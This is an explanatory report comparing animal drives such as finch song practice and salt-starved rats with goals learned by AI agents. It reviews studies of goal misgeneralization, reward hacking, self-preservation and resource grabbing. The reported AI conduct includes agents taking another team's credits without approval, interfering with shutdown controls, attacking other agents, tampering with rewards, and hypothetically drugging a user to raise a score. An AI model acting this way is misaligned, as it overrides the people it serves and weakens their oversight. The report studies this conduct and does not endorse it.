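Everyone in this debate agreed that curiosity is useful, since an animal that explores cautiously knows where to find food and how to escape. They disagreed about where the motive comes from, and most of the evidence favors evolution. Singh and colleagues add that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree. Neither eating nor solving a puzzle is itself reproduction, but both contribute to it, eating more directly.

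### A finch that has to practice while it sings badly

A young male zebra finch memorizes his father's song, then spends weeks trying to reproduce it. He practices tens or hundreds of thousands of times without coaching or rewards, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes uses the finch to argue that one reward signal can't do every job in a brain.

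Suppose a circuit in the finch's brain scores each song from 0 to 1, and an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5. If the reward for an hour of singing equals the score, a beginner that scores 0.1 will forage instead, and only an expert that scores 0.9 will practice. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the beginner gets 0.9 and keeps singing, but wrong notes are now rewarded more than right ones. Rewarding improvement, as Schmidhuber and Oudeyer did, doesn't solve the problem either, because a slow learner that improves by 0.01 a day would get almost no reward, even though it needs the most practice.

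The first reward could be enough for a bird that planned months ahead, because practicing now leads to songs that earn more reward later. But the bird would have to expect that improvement, and a chick that has never learned a song has no experience on which to base the expectation.

Byrnes's solution is to use two reward signals. The part of the brain that chooses the sounds gets more reward for better songs, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practicing when the songs are bad. Byrnes believes evolution found this solution and cites Fee and Goldberg's *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird* (2011), which concerns the first signal. The paper proposes that one brain circuit varies the song from one attempt to the next, and that a reward signal computed inside the brain then trains the basal ganglia, a region involved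 in learning movements, to favor the variations that worked. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, would carry the signal.

There is good evidence that this signal goes mainly where the bird needs it. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (2023), Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues sometimes played a 50-millisecond sound over one syllable of a bird's song, so that he seemed to hear himself make a mistake. In Area X, a part of the basal ganglia specialized for song, dopamine fell after a distorted syllable and rose after a clean one. This pattern appeared at all 19 recording sites in Area X, but at only 2 of 9 in another part of the basal ganglia. When a thirsty bird got water, dopamine rose in both places.

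The evidence for a separate urge to practice is less direct. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found that dopamine in the song area tracked how well a young finch sang each attempt. Duke University's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds* (2025) adds that dopamine rose whenever the bird practiced, even badly, and rose more when he sang better than was typical for his age. When the team blocked dopamine signaling in the basal ganglia, the birds practically stopped learning but still sang a lot. So the urge to sing doesn't seem to depend on the signal that improves the song.

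*Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression* (2021) reports that birds are more motivated to sing after a period in which they couldn't. The urge to sing resembles hunger in this way, although it doesn't reflect a shortage in the body's tissues.

None of these studies shows that practice becomes more rewarding the worse the bird sings, as Byrnes's rule requires. A simpler rule would also work, in which the bird gets 0.6 for singing at all, plus the score for the song. A beginner would then get 0.7 and prefer practice to foraging, and better notes would still bring more reward. That is a single reward, so Byrnes's argument doesn't prove that the finch needs two, although the 0.6 is itself a built-in drive. The rule would be wasteful, since an expert would get 1.5 and have the strongest motive to practice when he needed it least.

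### Why perception needs its own signal

In Byrnes's example, a camper whose whole brain learned from one bad experience with a spider became worse at seeing spiders. Separate learning signals avoid this problem. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes (2021) speculates that the part of the brain that recognizes objects gets its own reward for noticing whatever matters, good or bad. Someone who spots a lion in the grass is in danger, but their visual system worked correctly and should do the same next time. Byrnes has since said that the post contains important errors, and the idea remains a conjecture.

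His argument from speed doesn't depend on the anatomy. If a pilot and a gunner on the same ship get one shared grade after each battle, the gunner will sometimes get a good grade for bad shooting because the pilot flew well. These errors average out over enough battles, but both would learn faster from separate grades. Speed matters more for an animal, which often can't survive one serious mistake, than for a game-playing agent, which can lose thousands of times while the errors average out.

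### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An innate drive can also change what an animal wants without giving it any new experience to learn from. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this in 12 rats. Each time a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing.

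After at least 50 pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other levers didn't change. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

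A forager that relied on stored values would have avoided the lever until it had tasted the salt again and liked it. Even a planner that had learned from experience what was rewarding would have stayed away, because salt water this strong had always been disgusting. A planner could have known to approach the lever if it could apply its true reward rule to imagined events, as AlphaZero can work out who has won an imagined game. In an early post on the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes (2020) doubts that a brain can do this, because its real rewards depend on too many hormones, receptors and circuits.

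Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work:

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = r_t + \log\kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $\tilde{V}(s_t)$ is how attractive the cue is now, $r_t$ is its learned value, $\kappa$ represents the animal's bodily state, and the last term is the discounted value of whatever comes later. Normally $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If the lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing comes later, increasing $\kappa$ to 20 makes the lever worth $-2 + 3 = 1$. The formula doesn't explain why a lack of salt raised the value of only the salt lever.

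*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that the learning part of the rat's brain predicts that salt is coming. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem then combines that prediction with the state of the body and makes the lever attractive or repellent. In this account, the prediction is the same on both days, and only the innate response to it differs.

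Other rats have failed similar tests. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever. Robinson and Berridge cite comparable failures in which rats would not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

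Byrnes suspects that distance from the reward explains much of the difference. The salt arrived eight seconds after the lever appeared, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. After eating watermelon and then vomiting from too much wine, he set out the next morning to buy more watermelon, and felt sick only when he got near the stalls.

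These results complicate the devaluation test. The full rats kept pressing the lever out of habit but showed no appetite at the flap, so the answer depends on which behavior the experimenter measures. An animal may also stop pursuing something once it is no longer useful, even if it had wanted that thing for its own sake. The rats probably wanted salt for its own sake, but only while they lacked it, because evolution had made the reward depend on the need.

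### Means that became ends

Natural selection favored the pursuit of salt, song and new places only because it helped animals leave descendants, but rats and finches pursue these things without any idea of descendants. A commenter on Byrnes's 2020 post objected to his description of the salt experiment as evolution installing a goal in the rat. The commenter pointed out that selection scored only genetic fitness, and the rats ended up with no concept of it. They have complicated machinery that makes certain tastes and situations attractive. People find "eat salt when you need it" a simple and natural goal partly because their own brains contain similar machinery.

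Humans are the best subjects for a devaluation test here, because they can understand that a behavior no longer brings its evolutionary benefit. People who use contraception know that sex is unlikely to lead to children, and they still want it. By that standard, they want sex for its own sake, although it evolved as a means of reproduction.

The drives that evolution built in also overlap with Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals. Curiosity brings information, hunger brings resources and fear of pain helps an animal survive. A planner that cared only about descendants would pursue information, resources and survival as means to that end. Evolution produced animals that want these things directly, perhaps because a limited learner does better that way, as Singh and colleagues' simulation of a bird suggests. If training on a single score gave an AI system similar drives, the system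 could keep seeking information or resources after they had stopped improving its score.

### Where the analogy with AI training fails

Evolution could hardly have made leaving descendants an innate drive. A gene can help connect taste receptors to a reward circuit because every rat has taste receptors. But a brain would first have to learn the idea "leave descendants", and Byrnes argues that the genome has no practical way to pick out such an idea and mark it as desirable. He says the same about "sing well" and "don't die". Finches instead inherit a way to acquire a standard for singing. The chick memorizes a song and then judges its own attempts against that memory. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) explains that the chick therefore has to construct part of its own reward.

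AI developers aren't limited in this way. A pretrained language model already has some concept of a correct proof before anyone rewards it for producing one, and its developers can reward correct proofs directly instead of using a substitute such as hunger. But rewarding an outcome doesn't ensure that the model values it. A model that aimed to satisfy the program checking its answers would earn the same reward as one that aimed to be correct, as long as the program made no mistakes. Being able to reward the outcome directly therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect substitute goals in AI systems.

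Selection and AI training also differ in timing. Selection acts on an animal's whole life and changes only what later generations inherit. If a squirrel wastes a summer exploring, its low reproductive success doesn't correct its brain. AI training adjusts the same network repeatedly, so an agent that sacrifices reward for novelty will tend to lose the habit as training continues. In this respect, training is more like an animal's learning within its lifetime.

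Byrnes answered the commenter by distinguishing two analogies. In the first, AI training corresponds to evolution and the trained network to the whole animal. The salt rats are then a warning, because they care about salt and know nothing of fitness. In the second, the programmers who write the reward correspond to the genome, and the network that learns from it corresponds to the rat's cortex. The rats are then a success, because they sought salt the first time they lacked it, as their fitness required. Byrnes expects advanced AI to resemble the second case more closely.

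Current systems don't fit either analogy neatly. DeepSeek's training adjusted a whole network, much as evolution shapes a whole animal, but over thousands of steps in what amounts to a single lifetime. Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards, which came to favor seeking information, are a closer match for evolution. Evolution shows that an agent's goals can differ from the score that shaped it, but not how often they will in systems trained directly on the task reward.

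Selection couldn't act on how people would respond to modern contraception before it existed. Developers, however, can put an agent in a situation where something that used to raise its score no longer does, see how it responds and train it further. But they can do this only for situations they think of.

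## Keys without chests: when a means is pursued as an end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a situation of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent walks through a video-game maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys.

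The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The rules and the reward stayed the same, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it went after the images of the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the round trying to reach them while chests stayed closed.

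Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They describe the detours but don't count the useless keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more closely in a simpler version of the game. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents kept putting keys ahead of chests until the share of key-rich mazes in training reached about 10%.

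### Why the agent went for keys

An agent can open only as many chests as it has keys. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, it opens one fewer chest for each key it misses, but if it misses a chest, it can use the key on another. An agent that seeks out keys and opens the chests it passes therefore gets nearly all the available reward. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless, so the same behavior wastes time.

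Early in training, when the agent moves mostly at random, it also picks up keys more often than it opens chests, because every chest requires a key. After it has opened a few chests, getting a key raises its estimate of future reward, just as value spread from the berry back to the bush. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily partly because getting a key was less rare than opening a chest. They compare this to Singh and colleagues' finding that a limited agent can do better when rewarded for something other than the real objective. But Singh and colleagues built that drive into the reward, whereas this agent was never rewarded for keys.

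Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and chasing keys lowers the score only in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. An agent that chases keys everywhere then falls short of the best average score by at most $\alpha$:

$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{keys}} \le \alpha$$

If 1% of the mazes are key-rich and training stops within 2 percentage points of the best score, training may produce the key chaser. Even in a key-rich maze, the training pressure against chasing keys can be weak. Langosco and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.999, so a 50-step detour for useless keys lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%.

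Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually got better results by training more often on mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In keys and chests, however, one version of this method did worse than ordinary training. That version had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts, and the agent seldom did well in key-rich mazes.

### A habit or a value?

The key-rich mazes come close to a devaluation test, since the extra keys are no longer useful. But the agent had never had a chance to learn this, even though it could see the extra keys on the screen, and its training had ended before the test. Its behavior would have looked the same whether it valued keys or just had a habit of walking toward them.

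The agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't just repeating a memorized route. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether a path fits better with a program heading for some goal or with a fixed rule that picks each move from whatever lies directly ahead. In a simple grid, efficient paths to the wrong place counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For paths that wandered until they hit a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers generated these paths from simple rules and didn't apply the measure to the key collector. The measure also can't separate habits from values, because a habit of walking to the nearest key produces efficient paths too.

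The agent's attempts to reach the keys in its inventory suggest that it had learned a habit of moving toward anything that looked like a key. It already had those keys, so if it valued having keys, it had no reason to chase them.

Another game in the same study suggests that a trained agent may not have a single goal. The agent had learned to collect a coin that always lay beside the wall at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues then let it walk through the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to standing at the wall, but the part that chooses moves took the agent through it all 114 times.

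One way to tell a habit from a value is to let the agent keep learning after the reward stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, did this in a small grid. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and every step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square. A second agent had trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it now received those predictions as its reward. It kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

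The key collector had no internal reward for keys, so further training in key-rich mazes would probably have corrected its behavior, as the results with 10% key-rich mazes suggest. It had what this report calls a habit, which would still last if developers stopped training before release.

### When the reward pays for the means

In keys and chests, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. A reward can also be wrong because it treats a means as an end, and then more training makes matters worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imagined AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases. Developers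 often have a program learn a reward from people's choices, and such a reward can give credit for things that people chose only as a means.

In the simplest case, the learned reward $\hat{r}$ is a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value function $V$ (expected future reward):

$$\hat{r}(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V(s)$$

Even a small $\beta$ can do great harm. Suppose opening a chest gives a reward of 100 but takes about 100 steps each time, and standing next to it gives −1 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 per step for standing there, the agent earns more by standing there than by opening chests, which yields about 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward then never opens a chest and gets the worst possible score under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a world with three states, any fixed $\beta$ above zero leads to this result if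 the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

They think this happened in a 2018 experiment with Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely.

The same error could lead an agent to pursue survival as an end. If people want the agent to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps toward shutting down, the agent can keep collecting that reward only by staying on.

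### Does an agent trained on reward want reward?

The key collector pursued something that had led to reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a general account of how this could happen. Training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and this inner objective could differ from the reward. It might be a means that worked well throughout training. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments don't show that the agents searched in this way.

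Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and argues that reward shouldn't be expected to become an agent's main goal at all. The argument starts from what reward does in common learning algorithms. In a simple one, each action changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by an amount

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $G_t$ is the return that followed. The return only sets the size and direction of the change. If the agent picks up a key, opens a chest and gets 1, each of those moves becomes more likely in similar situations. The network doesn't need any concept of reward for this to work.

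Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. Turner argues that the robot would still have little reason to press the button, because its training has strengthened ways of finding and moving trash, not thoughts about the button. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash where it is.

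Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors wanting reward. Some algorithms are also proven to find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs apply only if the agent keeps trying every option, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

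Turner concedes that some people seem to value pleasure for its own sake, and that an agent that found the button early, while still trying things at random, might learn to press it. The argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and Turner had not analyzed how pretraining on text would change it. Turner adds that training on many different tasks could matter, because thinking about what the grader wants could help in all of them, while skill at moving trash earns reward only in trash tasks.

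The last two concessions matter for language models, which learn from text what a grader is before they face thousands of automatically checked tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, including opportunities to tamper with the reward. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. This supports the view that capable learners may come to aim at reward, but doesn't establish it. Exploiting a loophole earns reward, so training strengthens that behavior whether or not the model aims at reward, just as it strengthened picking up keys. Better evidence would be a model that chose reward over finishing its task the first time it could choose between them.

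In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its opponent, and then behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, including one about sharing with another player. Turner's account fits this result, because the training had strengthened a tendency that carried over to other situations. But a model that had learned to treat every task as a game to score in might behave the same way.

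### What each account predicts

These accounts differ in what they imply about terminal values:

| What the agent has learned | It finds out that keys no longer open chests | It can get reward without doing the task | What it values for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inner objective that once served the reward | Keeps collecting keys if keys are the objective | Refuses unless the reward helps the objective | A means that worked throughout training |
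| Many tendencies that reward strengthened (Turner) | Keeps collecting them, at least in familiar mazes | Mostly refuses | Various things, depending on the situation |
| An aim at reward itself | Stops at once | Accepts | Reward alone |

In the first two cases, a convergent means is especially likely to become an end. Unlike keys, which help only where there are chests, information helps with almost every task. Training would repeatedly strengthen information seeking and rarely include a task where it was useless, so $\alpha$, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, would be very small.

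The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about survival if nothing in training threatens it. A mistake in algebra can't get a language model switched off, so rewarding correct algebra doesn't directly reward staying on. Any interest the model shows in survival is more likely to come from the human text in its training data, or from working out that it must keep running to finish a task.

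An agent that aimed only at reward would have no terminal drive for resources or survival, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it would still have reason to protect whatever supplied the reward. Turner's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope making a similar point about the trash robot, which might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) puts the difference between survival as an end and survival as a means into two formulas. An agent that values survival itself chooses the policy that maximizes the first quantity, and an agent that survives only for the sake of reward maximizes the second:

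$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{alive}_t]\Big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_t\Big]$$

If an agent gets one point for every step it is running, the two quantities are equal, so no experiment in that world can distinguish the agents. The quantities differ in a task that gives reward only when the agent finishes and switches itself off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, running forever is worth 10 to the first agent and 0 to the second.

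### What language models write about instrumental goals

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test for behavior such as evading shutdown, self-replicating and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behavior.

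Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran these tasks on saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from 16 stages of its training. After the model had learned from worked examples, 25% of its answers showed instrumental behavior. The share rose to 38% after training on preferences between answers and to 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then fell to 12% by the end of training. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36% before preference training to 22% at the end.

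That is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers steadily makes a model seek survival and resources, and it fits the point about algebra. But a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. This kind of training often makes a model reason longer, so some later answers may have ended before the model reached a plan.

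InstrumentalEval isn't a devaluation test, because its tasks don't compare cases where survival or resources are useful and cases where they aren't. Some prompts also invite the behavior. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt and asks whether it would take steps that people might not notice. A model's written answer may not show what it would do.

### Energy, attacks and poison

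In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models act in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source provides 50. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

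In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so differences between models could easily be due to chance.

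The agents had no assigned task, so survival can't have been a means to one. The attacks could be evidence of a terminal value, but the agents also had little else to pursue. The prompt included the possibility of death, a list of their descendants and questions about their feelings, much like a story about a living creature. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to survival reasoning in human text. If they are right, the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, which makes it hard to say what they valued.

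Another experiment did give the models a task, to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. When the path crossed a poison zone that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only 33% of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of them.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival ahead of the task. But the models that entered the poison advanced only about 7 squares on average, against 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they apparently died before reaching the treasure. Even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had reason to stay out. A devaluation test would let the agent cross the poison and deliver the treasure before dying. If it still refused to cross, the task couldn't explain the refusal.

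The simulation also included a situation in which exploring was no longer much use, because agents had plenty of energy and a population limit stopped them from reproducing. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Moving used so little energy compared with the available food that the GPT-4o agents had almost no reason to stop, so they may not have been exploring for its own sake.

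### Survival as part of the mission

Linking survival to a task can make a model take more risks. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made risky choices in 8.2% of cases. Adding a paragraph that stressed that the model had to fulfill its mission, and couldn't do so once shut down, raised the figure to 46.4%. Paragraphs about the model's own worth or its long-term interests raised it only to 14.6% and 17.5%. We would expect this if survival were mainly a means, although the paragraph about the mission also warned the model that it would "become nothing".

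*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model advise on whether to replace one AI system with another. The model answers first as the system in use and then as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. A biased model exaggerates the downsides of switching when it would be replaced and dismisses them when it would take over. The better system is the same in both cases, so the task can't explain this reversal. But the second role has the model argue for its own installation, so it may simply be playing an advocate.

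Some models have also resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished. Ambiguous instructions explain much of this resistance, and it doesn't show that the models would resist with no task left to finish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, concludes that the studies it covers can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to how researchers set up a scenario.

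### Resources that no longer help

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the clearest devaluation test of language-model agents so far. It gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must close a budget gap to keep a cloud service from slowing down, and can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent must finish an analysis before its machine shuts down, and can interfere with the shutdown controls.

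The researchers then changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each version. These are the results for six of the eight versions:

| The shortcut is… | Official procedure | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, and would help | Works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, and would help with a task described as critical | Works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Covered only by a vague policy, and would help | Works | 14 (6.7%) |
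| Permitted, and would help | Works | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted, but useless for the task | Works | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, but needed to finish | Blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The two versions with permission make up the devaluation test. In both, an agent that valued extra credits or a longer running time for its own sake could have taken them freely. When they no longer helped with the task, the number of runs with a shortcut fell from 17 to 1. Unlike the key collector, these agents could read about their situation before acting, so they didn't need further training to learn that the benefit was gone.

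The high rate of shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked also suggests that agents took them to finish their work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the official procedure first. When one budget was still 500 credits short after safe savings, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team's account. GPT-5.5 reported the same gap and left the task unfinished.

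This is good evidence against a strong terminal drive for resources or continued operation in these models, at least in short office tasks. It is less informative about weak drives, because even useful shortcuts were uncommon. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases across all versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. A model that never takes a useful shortcut can't show a drop when the shortcut becomes useless. Some of the shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are only loosely related to survival or resources.

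*SysAdmin* (2026) also reports a low rate of power-seeking in its tests, at 1.82% of cases, including 0.87% for acquiring resources and 0.34% for self-preservation. A language model made these judgments. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of the power-seeking labels they checked and rejected 11.

Language-model agents can have habits that outlast their purpose. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stopped agents partway through household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but left the earlier steps, the current situation and the available actions in place. Agents often kept acting instead of pointing out that they no longer had a usable task. Some may have guessed the goal from what they had already done, which would be sensible. But an agent that keeps working without knowing what the work is for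 could also keep gathering information or resources after they stop being useful, even if it never valued them.

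## Four research programmes and the drives they would build in

The agents in those office tasks had learned mostly from human text, and their networks stopped changing before anyone used them. David Silver, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes all expect more capable systems to learn mainly from their own observations and actions, and each has proposed what should motivate them. Silver would reward agents for measured results in the world. Sutton would also let agents set themselves practice problems. LeCun would build in a fixed set of drives, and Byrnes hopes to copy the human drives behind kindness. Nobody has built any of these agents in full, so they can be compared mostly through arguments about their designs.

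### Silver: rewards from measured results

Developers often reward a language model when a human judge likes its answer. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that such an agent can't discover anything better than the judge can recognize. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good, rather than from an expert who approves the recipe on sight. A health assistant could be rewarded based on its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a science agent based on the measured strength of a new material. Each agent would learn from one long stream of experience, so it could work toward goals months or years away.

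Silver and Sutton repeat the 2021 argument that one such signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they concede that people also need to steer the agent, and a single fixed signal doesn't allow that. They therefore suggest that a neural network should read the user's requests and reactions and decide how much each signal counts. In a simple version, the reward would be a weighted sum:

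$$r_t = w_1 x_{1,t} + w_2 x_{2,t} + \cdots + w_n x_{n,t}$$

Each $x$ is a signal, such as steps walked or hours slept, and the network sets the weights $w$. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network can lower the weight on steps and raise the weight on sleep. The agent tries to increase $r$, while the network adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction.

A footnote describes the user's feedback as the overall objective and the combined signals as an intrinsic reward that serves it. This is close to Singh and colleagues' search for the simulated bird's best reward, except that the objective is the user's satisfaction rather than worms eaten. Singh and colleagues could discard a bad reward and start again with a new bird, but a user can't start over or undo what the agent did while the reward was wrong.

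Silver and Sutton think an adjustable reward could make agents safer. If an agent began making too many paperclips, people's concern could lead the network to change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also admit that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment between an agent's goals and what people want.

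Silver has since left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own actions, without pre-training or imitation. This plan is more ambitious than AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, which started with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

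A successful superlearner would be much better evidence for the 2021 conjecture than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it couldn't have learned to explore from human writing. It would therefore need another source of exploration. Silver and Sutton call for new exploration methods and mention curiosity among the classic ones, so their proposal doesn't exclude a curiosity bonus. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, worked with Silver on the 2019 study in which a network learned to reward agents for seeking information.

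### Byrnes's objection to the plan

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but expects an agent of this design to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

Suppose the health assistant earns 1 point for every 10,000 steps on the user's fitness tracker, so a long walk earns about 1 point. Byrnes points out that the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the shaker registered two steps a second, the agent would earn about 17 points a day. If the user objects and the network shifts the weight to sleep, the agent could drug the user to earn more. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes calls the set of possible weights a snake pit because a clever way of choosing among them doesn't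 help if every choice leads to dangerous behavior.

The same agent would have reasons to seek resources. If its goal is for the user to learn Spanish over five years, money would help it hire tutors, train better successors or bribe the examiner, and copies of itself could earn that money faster. The agent gains more from such preparations when it counts reward over a longer period. Rewarding it only for the next hour would reduce the problem but also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

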